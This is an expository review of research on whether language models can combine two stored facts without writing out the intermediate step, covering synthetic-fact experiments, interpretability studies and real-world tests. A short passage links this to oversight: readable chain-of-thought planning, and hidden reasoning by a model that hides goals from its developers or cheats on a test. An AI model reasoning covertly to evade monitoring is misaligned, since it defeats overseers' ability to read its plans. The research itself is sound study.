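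Their other attempt changed what the training rewards. Ordinary training on an immediate answer checks only the final town, and gives the same credit to a model that has memorized "Russ's spouse, Showing" as to one that found Hay on the way. Balesni and colleagues therefore added a signal for the unwritten step. They took the network's internal numbers at layer 10 of 32, at the last token of the phrase that describes the spouse, and trained on

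L = L_LM + c × L_aux,

where L_LM is the ordinary loss, c a small constant, and L_aux a penalty that shrinks as those internal numbers come to stand for Hay. They defined "stand for Hay" in two ways. The logit lens treats layer 10 as though it were the last layer, converts its numbers into a prediction of the next word, and penalizes the network unless that word is "Hay". The embed lens measures how closely the numbers resemble the list that represents the word "Hay" when the model reads it as input.

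The penalty fell to zero for the practice couples, so the network had learned to produce the right spouse at layer 10. It did not learn to do this for the test couples, although it could name their spouses when asked, and its immediate answers did not improve. Apparently it had memorized 450 spouses at layer 10 without learning to find any others there. Balesni and colleagues also point out that the signal rewards the network for finding Hay but not for using Hay to look up a town. Rewarding that second step would take much more computation, and they did not attempt it.

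### Facts that arrive together

The models did much better when the two facts came in the same text. In one version of the experiment, every training document gave the marriage and the birthplace together. For example, the reply to a request about Russ was that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in Showing. With nothing else changed, Llama answered some of the combined questions about test couples correctly without writing anything first. It also succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt listed the couple's facts among those of ten other couples, in random order.

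The success with shared documents is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. "Showing" follows "Russ" in such a document, so training can link the town to Russ directly, without Hay. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation. They also tried making the documents harder by adding sentences about the couple's heights and love of climbing between the two facts, which did little harm. When they mixed in three other couples, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy was at chance, though the loss was still slightly lower than on shuffled answers.

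Even the result with three other couples does not show that the model reached the town through Hay. A model that had learned only which four towns appeared in Russ's document, and picked one at random, would be right a quarter of the time. To rule this out, the researchers would have to show that the model favored the right town over the other three in the document, but they compared the answers only with shuffled ones from the whole test set.

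This doubt doesn't arise when the facts are in the prompt, because the model has never seen them before and has to connect them on the spot. But it can read both facts from its context, so it doesn't look them up in its weights. Models need a lot of training to do even this. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* tested models trained from scratch, the largest with eight billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text. Each model was given seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. Guessing scores 33.3%. The largest transformers reached about 50%, and most of their lead over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of other text were included with the facts.

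### One invented fact and one real one

The experiment that changed the paper's conclusion combined facts about invented people with facts the model had learned in pretraining. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, had fine-tuned models on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and found that they could then say what language people speak in John Doe's city. Balesni and colleagues built 17 sets of about 20 similar facts, with each set linking invented people to one kind of real thing. In one set, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They taught Llama 3 8B Instruct one set at a time and then asked, for example, for the release year of Nadia's favorite language, without letting the model write "Scala" first.

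Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and knew about 65% of the real facts it needed, such as who created Scala. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, averaged over 63 kinds of question and three training runs per set, and its loss on the correct answers was well below its loss on shuffled answers. Since it can't answer a question without knowing the real fact, it combined the facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it had both.

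Llama can't have used a shortcut here, because Nadia is invented and the fine-tuning data never mentioned a release year. It must have gone from Nadia to Scala and from Scala to the year in its weights, without writing out either step. This is a clear counterexample to the strict claim that a model must state a stored fact before acting on it.

It also rules out the simplest explanation of the failure with Russ and Hay, that fine-tuning stores facts in a form the model can't use without writing out its reasoning. The fact about Nadia came from fine-tuning too, and Llama could use it. Balesni and colleagues say the result surprised them, and they don't explain the contrast. In preliminary runs, they found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the rewording of the facts did not account for it.

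### From a curse to a set of lessons

The first version, dated 25 November 2024, drew a broad conclusion from the result with Russ and Hay, that language models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning". It suggested that the cause might be built into the architecture, as with the reversal curse. It also tested nine commercial and open models on real facts. Without a chain of thought, these models scored zero on more than half of the question categories, which the researchers interpreted as the same limitation. Where the models succeeded, the researchers suspected that the two facts had appeared together in the pretraining text.

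If that conclusion had held, it would have been good news for AI safety. Balesni and colleagues reasoned that an AI agent unable to combine facts silently would have to plan in writing, where people can read the plan. A model that hid its goals from its developers would also be less dangerous, because pursuing a hidden goal probably takes unwritten reasoning.

The revised paper keeps all the experiments on Russ and Hay and adds Nadia. It now states that language models are "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning. The tests on real facts now cover 19 models and have moved to an appendix. The lesson of the new title is to beware of spurious successes with real facts and spurious failures with invented ones. In the first version, Balesni and colleagues had concluded too much from a spurious failure with invented facts.

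They also became more cautious in their conclusions about safety. A model that planned to cheat on a test would need facts about the test, and these might already be in its context or be far easier for it to recall than trivia about invented couples. Two-hop questions are therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do without a chain of thought. The researchers recommend testing directly whether agents can carry out harmful tasks without one.

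Much of the original finding still holds after the revision. Four models, including GPT-4o, scored at chance when combining two new facts learned apart, and a score of 20% with one real fact is a modest success.

### Is fine-tuning to blame?

Balesni and colleagues raise two objections to their own design. One is that fine-tuning may not teach synthetic facts the way pretraining would. They reply that training on 30 wordings of each fact teaches a model the fact itself and not just a sentence, as its success with a chain of thought shows. They add that the reversal curse appears in both pretraining and fine-tuning. These arguments are reasonable but indirect. A more direct test would be to pretrain a model on invented facts and ask it the same kind of question.

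In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Marti and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 100,000 invented biographies, gave each person a friend and an enemy, and trained models from scratch, so that no fact came from fine-tuning. For people whose facts had appeared only separately in training, the models recalled 97% of single facts, such as someone's birth date or the name of their friend, but answered about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when that friend was born. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million weights all scored 1% on the two-hop questions.

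Next, Karmim and colleagues added texts to the pretraining data that combined facts about some of the people. Texts that left out the friend's name, as a two-hop question does, raised accuracy on new questions about these people to 62%, and a mixture of formats raised it to 83%. Texts that included the friend's name left accuracy at 8%, the same as without any combined texts that could help. This matches the biographies, where practice with hints barely helped immediate answers. Accuracy for people who appeared in no combined text stayed at 1% or 2% in all nine conditions. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the texts taught the model associations about particular people, not a general way of combining facts.

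These models are tiny, the researchers ran each condition once, and in some conditions the models also lost many single facts about the people left out. But in the condition with the best recall, they still recalled 97% of those facts and scored 1% on the combinations. So the failure with Russ and Hay also happens with facts learned in pretraining, not just in fine-tuning, if the model has never had to combine them.

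The other objection is about the ratio of combined to single facts. Each practice couple in the Spouses data contributes one combined fact and two single facts, and in the grokking experiments this ratio largely determined how fast a model learned to chain facts. The Spouses data also had only 450 practice couples, while the biography models had needed practice on tens of thousands of people.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, gave their models far more practice at combining facts. They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people, and trained small transformers on ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. The models learned to combine two facts, but only if both had appeared in the right place in other two-hop questions. To name Bob's mother's boss, a model needed to have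 seen "Bob's mother" as the first step of one two-hop question and the mother's boss as the second step of another. More practice therefore helped only with the facts used in it, and the facts about the 243 test couples are not used in any.

Johnston and colleagues also measured how much room the facts take up. With N people and R relations, storing each relation once takes about

N × R × log₂ N

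bits. A model that memorized the answer to every two-hop question separately would need R times as much. A model with one copy of each fact for the opening step and another, higher up, for the closing step would need twice as much. For 10,000 people and 17 relations, leaving names and other details aside, one copy comes to about 2.3 million bits, two copies to 4.5 million, and separate answers to 38 million. Earlier work had found that transformers hold about 2 bits per weight, so the size at which a model begins to answer well gives away how it stores the facts.

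The results for models that answered immediately best fit two stored copies of the facts. Those for models that wrote a chain of thought fit a single copy, because the model processes a written name from the bottom layer again and can use the same store a second time. The measurement is rough, and Johnston and colleagues got 1.6 bits per weight on single facts rather than 2. They also searched the networks' internal numbers for the unwritten middle name and did not find it. Their largest model had 15 million weights.

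If models do need a second copy, Llama was bound to fail on the test couples, because no training example gave it a reason to store Hay's birthplace where it could use the fact without writing out the intermediate step. Scala's release year, by contrast, may well have served as the last step of a chain many times, because pretraining text often refers to things indirectly and then adds a detail about them. But Nadia's favorite language had never been a first step, so by Johnston and colleagues' rule Llama should have failed on her. Zhang and colleagues, who trained small transformers on abstract symbols, found a looser rule that fits better. After long training, their models could use a new fact as the first step if the last fact had already been the last step in other chains. When the last fact was new to that role, the models always failed.

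Johnston and colleagues' experiments may not reflect ordinary training, because they trained their models only on the answers to questions, while a language model learns to predict every token it reads. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained on every token. Both a standard transformer and a looped one answered almost none of the questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop example. Zhang and Chen then designed a loop that passes the bridge entity to its next round as an input word. Two of its three variants became almost perfect when trained on answers alone. With training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model still remembered both facts.

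### Reruns in 2026

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) repeated the experiment with invented people and real things, using 18 sets and 1,380 questions. It also repeated the logit-lens and embed-lens training and tried a new signal. The table gives the share of two-hop questions that each model answered correctly without a chain of thought. The last row gives the model's accuracy when the question named the real thing directly, which is the most any method could be expected to reach.

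| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Embed lens | 17% | 11% |
| Logit lens | 22% | 20% |
| Shi's method | 49% | 41% |
| Real thing named in the question | 67% | 66% |

The rerun reproduces the original's modest success, and the two lenses again add little. Shi's method differs from the lenses mainly in its target. In one of the sets, an invented woman, Zara Hughes-Marsjanska, works at a real bridge. Shi trains the model so that the phrase "the bridge where Zara Hughes-Marsjanska works" produces, at a chosen layer, the same internal numbers that the bridge's name produces in a plain sentence. The method uses no two-hop practice, and it recovers about three quarters of Llama's performance when the name is in the prompt, compared with a quarter for ordinary fine-tuning. Balesni and colleagues had suspected that a network represents Hay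 differently as an answer and as a starting point, and their lenses may have trained for the wrong representation.

Given Shi's result, it is hard to maintain that models can't use fine-tuned facts in unwritten reasoning. But the result has little bearing on Russ and Hay, because in all of Shi's tests the model had known the middle item since pretraining. Nobody in these experiments taught a model the marriage and the birthplace separately and then got it to combine them reliably without practice on those same facts.

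A larger model helped only modestly, at least at the sizes Shi tried. On a different set of questions, Shi gave models a false fact about a real person, such as a new citizenship, and asked for something that follows from it, such as that person's head of state. After ordinary fine-tuning, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights was right 30% of the time and one with 14 billion was right 38% of the time. The same models scored 54% and 61% when the question relied on the original facts, so the gap was about the same at both sizes, 24 and 23 points.

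Much larger models have become far better at combining facts learned in pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answers 60% of two-hop questions correctly, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4. Balesni and colleagues left open how the ability to combine newly taught facts grows with model size, and a model with 14 billion weights is too small to show whether that ability has improved as much.

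## Inside the network: why the second lookup fails

Llama could state that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, but it couldn't work out in a single forward pass that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. To find out where the process fails, researchers have read and replaced the numbers inside networks as they answer, and have trained small networks from scratch to control every fact they learn. They have attributed the failure to the order of the layers, the form in which the network holds the intermediate name (here, Hay), too little practice, and gaps in what the network learned during pretraining.

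### Too late for the second lookup

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested whether the first lookup finishes after the network has already passed the layers that hold the second fact. They gave six pretrained models, with about 7 billion to 70 billion weights, two-hop questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they removed the questions it could answer with part of the prompt missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". They compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong even though it could state both facts.

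Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes to see what a network had computed at each point. The method copies the numbers for one token at one layer into a second run of the model, on an unrelated prompt that lists a few names with short descriptions. The copied numbers take the place of the next name, and the model continues by naming and describing whatever they represent. If numbers taken from the word "Imagine" make it write about John Lennon, the researchers conclude that the network has identified the performer by that layer.

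The bridge entity appeared at the end of the first hop in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 9 of 32 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last word of the prompt around layer 13 or 14. When it failed, the bridge entity appeared around layer 12. The hypothesis predicts this delay, but in Llama 2 13B and the smaller of the two Pythia models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failures than in successes.

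In a further experiment, Biran and colleagues ran a prompt, saved the numbers from a later layer, and ran the prompt again with those numbers inserted at an earlier layer. This let the early layers, which may hold facts that the late ones lack, work on the partial result. The method, called back-patching, produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions a model had missed. For Llama 3 8B, the figure was 47% when they patched the last word of the prompt.

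Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some of the repairs may be luck. Using the method to answer questions would require knowing in advance which pair to choose, and they expected chain of thought to work far better. Still, they got many right answers without adding any facts or training. In those cases the second fact was in the weights, and a rerun could retrieve it.

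Timing alone can't explain the failure on the Russ and Hay question. Balesni and colleagues calculated that if the layers storing the two facts fell in a random order, a model should still be able to answer at least half the questions, but their models did no better than chance.

Wang and colleagues saw a more complete failure in their 8-layer transformer, which never learned to chain facts it had seen only on their own. After long training, its layers up to the fifth found the bridge entity and the layers above looked up the second fact. For facts it had seen only on their own, the lower layers still found the right bridge entity, but the upper layers didn't produce the answer. Training had stored a fact in the upper layers only if some practice question used it as a second step. Comparing two people's ages worked for such facts because the network could look up both ages in the lower layers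 at the same time.

### A name as output and as input

In a two-hop question, the bridge entity is the output of the first lookup and the input of the second. A network trained on single facts learns these two roles from different examples. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, suspected that nothing makes the network treat the entity as the same thing in both roles.

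Researchers trained a GPT-2-style model on facts leading from a to b and from b to c. They gave it a and the first relation, r₁, and took the internal numbers from the point where it was about to answer b. They then substituted these numbers for b in the question that asks for c. If the model had processed them as b, it would have answered c, but it failed completely on pairs of facts it had never been trained to combine.

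Lin and colleagues' remedy, which they call an identity bridge, is to add training examples in which the model sees b and has to answer b. These examples contain no information about a or c, much like the "Bob is Bob" sentences that Ma and colleagues used against the reversal curse. With the identity bridge, every kind of model Lin and colleagues tried could answer some two-hop questions without having seen any in training.

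To explain this, Lin and colleagues analyzed a one-layer network that only adds. It has a grid with a row for every word that can occur in a question and a column for every possible answer. It adds up the rows for the words in the question and gives the answer with the highest total. Let a₁ be Russ, b₁ Hay and c₁ Showing, with two more couples, and let r₁ mean "spouse" and r₂ "birthplace". The scores below come from an example in their proof, worked out for three couples. They satisfy all the training examples, though training would settle on a slightly different grid.

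| Words in the question | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| b₁ | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| r₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| r₂ | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₁ + r₁ | **1.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| b₁ + r₂ | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | **1.5** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a₁ + r₁ + r₂ | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 | **0.75** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

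The relation rows determine only what kind of answer the network gives. The row for r₁ favors spouses and the row for r₂ favors towns. Since r₂ is the stronger of the two, the network answers with a town when both are in the question. The row for a₁ determines which town, with 0.25 for c₁ and −0.25 for the other towns.

Training produces this preference even though no example paired a₁ with c₁. The b₁ row must have high scores for both b₁, because of the b-to-b example, and c₁, because Hay was born in Showing. The a₁ row must have a high score only for b₁. Training tends toward the simplest grid, as measured by the nuclear norm in Ma and colleagues' proof, and a grid is simpler when its rows are multiples of one another. In the table, the a₁ row is exactly half the b₁ row, so Russ also gets a score for Showing.

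Without the b-to-b examples, nothing in training makes the b₁ row score b₁ highly, and the two rows no longer have anything in common. According to Lin and colleagues' analysis, the a₁ row then doesn't score the right town above the others. The relation rows can't change that, because they add the same amount to all three towns. The network answers b₁ and names Hay when asked for a birthplace. Lin and colleagues prove both the success and the failure for the adding network. Both proofs assume one condition on the form of the solution, and the proof of success also assumes a large number of couples.

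The adding network arguably doesn't reason in two steps. It has only one layer, so it can't look up Hay and then Hay's birthplace. Leaving r₁ out of the question shows this. The rows for a₁ and r₂ add up to 1.25 for c₁, 0.75 for the other towns and at most −0.25 for any spouse, so if asked where Russ himself was born, the network would answer Showing, Hay's birthplace.

Lin and colleagues found signs of the same thing in real language models. They fine-tuned pretrained models on real facts, then gave them prompts with the first relation cut out. For example, a question about the city where a novel's author was born became one about the city where the novel "was born". When fine-tuning taught a model to answer the full question, it also made the right answer more likely in the shortened prompt. That likelihood rose only slightly for questions the model still got wrong. Biran and colleagues'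 filter was meant to remove questions that a model can answer this way.

The shortcut works less well as the number of relations grows. With a single first relation, the models answered nearly every two-hop question correctly. Lin and colleagues then gave each starting person up to nine relations, each leading to a different answer. Accuracy fell steadily in the adding network, in ordinary GPT-2-style models, and in 12-layer models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. In the adding network, a relation's row is the same for everyone, so it can't identify Russ's answer among the nine. When the researchers kept the b-to-b examples for only some of the bridge entities, accuracy closely followed the share they had kept. A general skill of chaining facts would have carried over to the remaining bridge entities.

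Two changes to the training recovered much of the lost accuracy: starting from smaller random weights and using stronger weight decay, which pushes weights toward zero. In networks trained this way, the internal numbers for "a₁, r₁" moved closer to those for b₁, and accuracy rose as they did. This looks much more like a real first step whose result the network can use, and the facts themselves did not have to change.

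In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) give a related account in which two-hop reasoning is a form of analogy. If a and b both lead to the answer b, the network comes to represent them alike, and whatever it learns about b then applies to a. They prove that a simplified transformer can transfer a fact from one thing to another if it learns what the two have in common before it learns the fact. If it learns the fact first, it can fit all the training examples and still fail to transfer anything. Results from experiments with models of up to eight billion weights were broadly consistent with this account.

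It is doubtful how far this explains Russ and Hay. Lin and colleagues found that snapshots of the OLMo models could repeat a name on request almost without error, and concluded that pretraining already supplies something like an identity bridge. But Llama failed even though it can surely repeat "Hay", an ordinary English word, so being able to copy a name is apparently not enough. Shi had more success, with facts like the one about Nadia, by training a model to treat a description of a thing like its name.

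### How much practice, and how many layers

Wang and colleagues' explanation for why a network learns to chain facts, rather than only memorize the answers to its training questions, is that chaining takes less storage. In one of their main runs, the training data held 7.2 conclusions for each basic fact, so a network that memorized everything had to store 8.2 items per fact, counting the fact itself. A network that chains needs at most two copies of each basic fact, the number that Johnston and colleagues' measurements also pointed to. The network memorizes first because that is quicker, and weight decay then slowly moves it toward chaining. Stronger weight decay sped up the change. At 18 conclusions per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data.

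In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder longer chains are to learn. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on facts about 500 invented people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training data included every individual fact and a sample of questions with two, three or four hops, and the test used combinations the model hadn't seen.

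With 20,000 two-hop questions in training, the model answered 99.9% of new ones correctly. With the same number of three-hop questions, it answered 2.5%, close to guessing, and it needed ten times as many to reach 94.6%. For four hops, fifty times the two-hop number brought accuracy to only 6.3%, and a hundred times brought it to 100%. Yao and colleagues describe the growth in training questions needed as exponential, though their evidence covers three chain lengths and two sets of invented people.

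The number of possible questions grows even faster. The invented world has 40,000 two-hop questions, 800,000 three-hop questions and 16 million four-hop questions, so the successful models had trained on a half, a quarter and an eighth of them, respectively. The need for more training data seems to come from the number of ways to combine relations, not from the number of facts in a chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the model learned four-hop questions from the original 20,000 training questions.

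Teaching the easier questions first helped a great deal. A model trained on two-hop, then three-hop, then four-hop questions needed only five times the original amount for four hops. Mixing the easier questions in from the start helped only a little, and four hops still took a hundred times the original amount.

Wang and colleagues found that only the ratio of conclusions to basic facts mattered, not the amount of data. Yao and colleagues' result conflicts with this less than it seems to, because they kept the facts fixed and added questions, which also raises the ratio. Neither result helps with Russ and Hay, because no combined practice question used their facts.

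Yao and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read names from the four-hop model's internal numbers, and found every bridge entity at the last token before the answer. They then swapped in numbers from a question that differed in one bridge entity and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. The effect was largest in layer 1 for the first name, mainly in layers 2 and 3 for the second, and in higher layers for later names. Each lookup uses its own layers, so a longer chain needs a deeper network.

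They support this with a theorem. If a transformer answers k-hop questions for every possible set of relations, then its number of layers L must satisfy

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H),

where p is the number of bits in each internal number, d how many numbers the network keeps per token, and H the number of attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens. The proof treats the words before the person's name as a sender and those after it as a receiver. The attention heads can pass only so many bits between them, and a longer chain of relations can take more bits to describe. The theorem assumes that where the heads attend doesn't depend on the person in the question.

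The bound is far too loose to explain the experiment. For the smallest GPT-2, with 768 numbers per token, 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, the lower line comes to about 1.2 million, so a single layer would satisfy the theorem for a chain of a million hops. The evidence that four hops take several layers comes from what Yao and colleagues observed in the trained network. Their largest models had about 770 million weights, so it is hard to say how the number of layers needed grows in models a thousand times larger.

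With long training, facts can sometimes be more useful in a model's weights than in its context. Wang and colleagues built a task in which a model had to compare two people's attributes without having read the values, using only comparisons with other people. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model in 2024, got 28.7% right with all the facts in its context, and 11.3% when it could also reason in writing. Guessing would have scored 33.3%. Most of its written answers concluded that the question had no answer. A small transformer trained far past the point of fitting its data scored 99.3%. It had worked out most of the missing values during training, the second of the two routes Evans described in 2023, so it had few steps left to chain together when it was asked a question.

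### What pretraining leaves behind

Most of the failures above occur when the new fact is needed for the second step. A new fact can work better in the first step, as Llama's answers about Nadia and Scala showed. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, who had taught models that John Doe lives in Tokyo, trace this to what they call extractive structures. In their account, some parts of the network store the new fact, earlier parts direct the question to it, and later parts turn the result into an answer. They argue that pretraining builds the earlier and later parts whenever a model reads a consequence of something it has already learned. On this account, the model can already get from a city to its language before it learns about John Doe, and the new fact only has to supply "Tokyo" for that step.

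On this account, a model should build such a structure only if it reads the facts before their consequences, since otherwise it has nothing stored to draw on. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt found this effect in several pretrained models of seven to nine billion weights. Xu and colleagues' theorem concerns a different order, but in both cases two models can read the same texts and end up with different abilities.

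Some facts are also easier to build on than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support further inferences, from inert ones, which the model can only recite. One test teaches a model to connect Paris with "crab" and checks whether it then connects Munich with "crab", which it can do only through something it already knows about both cities. The best predictor of success was whether a simple linear formula could extract the relevant fact from the model's internal numbers before fine-tuning. This was a better predictor than the model's ability to recall the fact, and it still predicted success after the researchers controlled for how often the names occur. If this holds widely, a recall test is a poor way to find out whether a model can use a fact.

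### Steps and shortcuts in trained models

Two-step reasoning does happen in large commercial models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features representing Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model can use both routes to produce one answer.

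In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that a network does one lookup after another. If it did, the answer should become readable in later layers than the bridge entities. They tested this with Patchscopes on GPT-J, which has six billion weights, and Llama 3 8B, using real questions of up to four hops that the models answered correctly. In Llama's four-hop questions, the answer was readable at the last word of the prompt from about layer 4 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the subject of the question only around layer 5 or 6.

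They report that this inversion grows with the number of hops, but their averages show its strongest form only in that one case. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average, even with four hops. The counts of individual questions are more convincing. Among the Llama questions where Patchscopes could read both names, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases.

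A name that is readable at layer 4 may not have been fully looked up by then, because Patchscopes inserts the copied numbers into a new run, whose layers may finish a lookup that the original run had only begun. Liu and colleagues also warn that copies from the lowest layers can produce common names, such as countries, by chance. After they filtered out descriptions that had little to do with the question, the inversion remained in Llama's four-hop averages.

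They propose that a network recalls many likely facts at once, some of them prompted directly by the last words of the question, and that attention in the deeper layers picks out the answer. For example, a question that ends by asking for a country's capital already makes some capitals more likely than others. They liken this early signal to intuition. To test its effect on the answer, they replaced internal numbers with ones from a run with the subject scrambled. In GPT-J, doing this in the low layers hurt the answer more at the end of the prompt than at the subject. In Llama 3 8B, it hurt much less. The stronger model relied less on the early signal, which fits with Liu and colleagues' suggestion that weaker models rely on it when they can't work through the steps.

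Liu and colleagues reinterpret back-patching in the same way. Biran and colleagues think it gives a late result another pass through the layers that hold the second fact, while Liu and colleagues think it strengthens the recall of later facts in general. The experiment can't decide between these accounts because both predict that some patches will help.

### Which explanations can be true together

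The timing explanation and the explanations from Wang and Lin mostly concern different failures. Large pretrained models answer some two-hop questions and miss others, as they would if the first step sometimes finished too late. A score of zero needs a stronger cause. Either the second fact is absent from the upper layers, or the bridge entity is in a form those layers can't use.

Those two causes are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues identified the bridge entity with the logit lens, which showed that it was present as an output but not that the upper layers could use it as input. Looped designs help separate the causes because every pass has access to every stored fact. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between layers improved chaining with unpracticed facts, which suggests that the upper layers had lacked a copy of those facts. But Zhang and Chen's looped transformer failed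 on such facts until they passed the bridge entity to the next round as an input word, which suggests that the entity's form was the problem. Both causes probably matter.

The findings about data fit either cause. Training on more practice questions, and on easier ones first, favors storing facts in the upper layers or representing a name the same way in both of its roles. Pretraining could already have done this for common facts by forming extractive structures.

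The main disagreement is over whether the network passes through the bridge entity at all. Lin and colleagues' adding network doesn't, and Liu and colleagues think that large models often don't have to. The swap from Texas to California is strong evidence that a model does, because changing only the bridge entity changed the answer in the right way. Nobody has measured how often models take each route in ordinary use. The difference matters most for new combinations, where a direct connection from Russ to Showing would also make the model give the wrong town when asked where Russ was born.

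### Passing a thought back without writing it down

If the problem is that late results can't reach early layers, a network could send them back without adding anything to the context. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does this while processing a question a few tokens at a time. After each piece, a small added block uses the numbers from a layer near the top of the network to produce a short thought, such as the result of one calculation. Another block compresses the thought into a fixed-size set of numbers, which the network adds just above its first layer when it processes the next piece. The training data specify what each thought should be and where it belongs.

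Amos and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. One set of two-hop questions used facts from the fine-tuning data, and the other used facts the model already knew.

| Method | New facts | Known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 33.5% | 31.9% |
| Written chain of thought | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| Thinking States | 54.9% | 43.1% |
| Coconut | 33.7% | 32.6% |

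The model matched written reasoning on both sets without changing the context. But the added block generates its thoughts as words, one token at a time, and a person can read them, so the model still states the intermediate fact outside the text of its answer. Coconut, an earlier method, also feeds results from late layers back into the network, but as raw numbers that are not trained to stand for particular words. It did hardly better than answering at once. In this comparison, a route from the top of the network to the bottom was not enough, and the model also had to learn what to send along it. This partly supports Lin and colleagues' view that the form of the bridge entity matters.

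Results from the same model support the timing explanation. On simple arithmetic problems, Amos and colleagues varied the layer from which the added block reads its thoughts. Accuracy rose steadily as they moved to higher layers, by nearly 20 percentage points in all. Written reasoning still scored much better, at 60.5% against 42.2%, partly because the model forms its thoughts while reading, often before it reaches the question at the end, and may calculate the wrong quantity. When Amos and colleagues put a copy of the question at the start of the problems the model had missed, its score rose to 48.7%.

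## Real-world facts: two and three steps without writing

Commercial language models are far larger than most of the networks that researchers have studied internally, and their training text mentions real people, countries and chemical elements many times. They should therefore be better at chaining such facts than Llama was with Russ and Hay. This is hard to prove because a model may have memorized the answer to the whole question, and the early results depended heavily on how carefully the testers had ruled this out.

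### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often got the combined question wrong even though they could answer both of its parts. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap, which *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines as the share of examples on which a model gets both single steps right and the combination wrong. The same paper reports the gap in newer models, including some from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, on tasks ranging from translating a word's antonym into Spanish to giving the birth year of a book's author.

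Small models still often fail to combine two facts they know. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights on 20 handwritten chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Each model knew at least 19 of the first facts and all 20 of the second, but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. Qwen3, which knew every fact, failed 8 of the 20 combinations (40%). The models typically stopped at the bridge entity, for example answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

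### Ruling out memory and guesswork

The true gap may be larger than such tests suggest, since some of the correct answers may not involve two steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) took the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used and searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for documents that mention both the celebrity and the answer. They found at least one for 85% of the questions, and for every question about the capital of a celebrity's country. Such a document doesn't prove that a model memorized the link, but it could have taught the model to go straight from the celebrity to the answer, as shared documents may have taught Llama to go straight from Russ to Showing.

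Yang and colleagues therefore built a new set of questions from Wikidata. One of their examples is about the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States. A model could also reach that answer from her nationality. They left out types of question in which some other familiar fact connects the start of the chain to its end. They also left out questions in which the starting name gives away the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" gives away the country.

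That left about 100,000 questions. Yang and colleagues then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and removed every question whose starting name and answer appeared in the same document, reducing the set to 7,232. They used public collections as a substitute because the companies behind the leading models don't publish their training text. As a further check, they searched Google for the remaining pairs, and the strongest results held up.

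A model can also guess, so Yang and colleagues asked each question again with the starting name removed, so that it mentioned only "the person". If the model still gave the right answer, they dropped the question for that model. They also dropped replies that listed several candidates or included the bridge entity before the answer.

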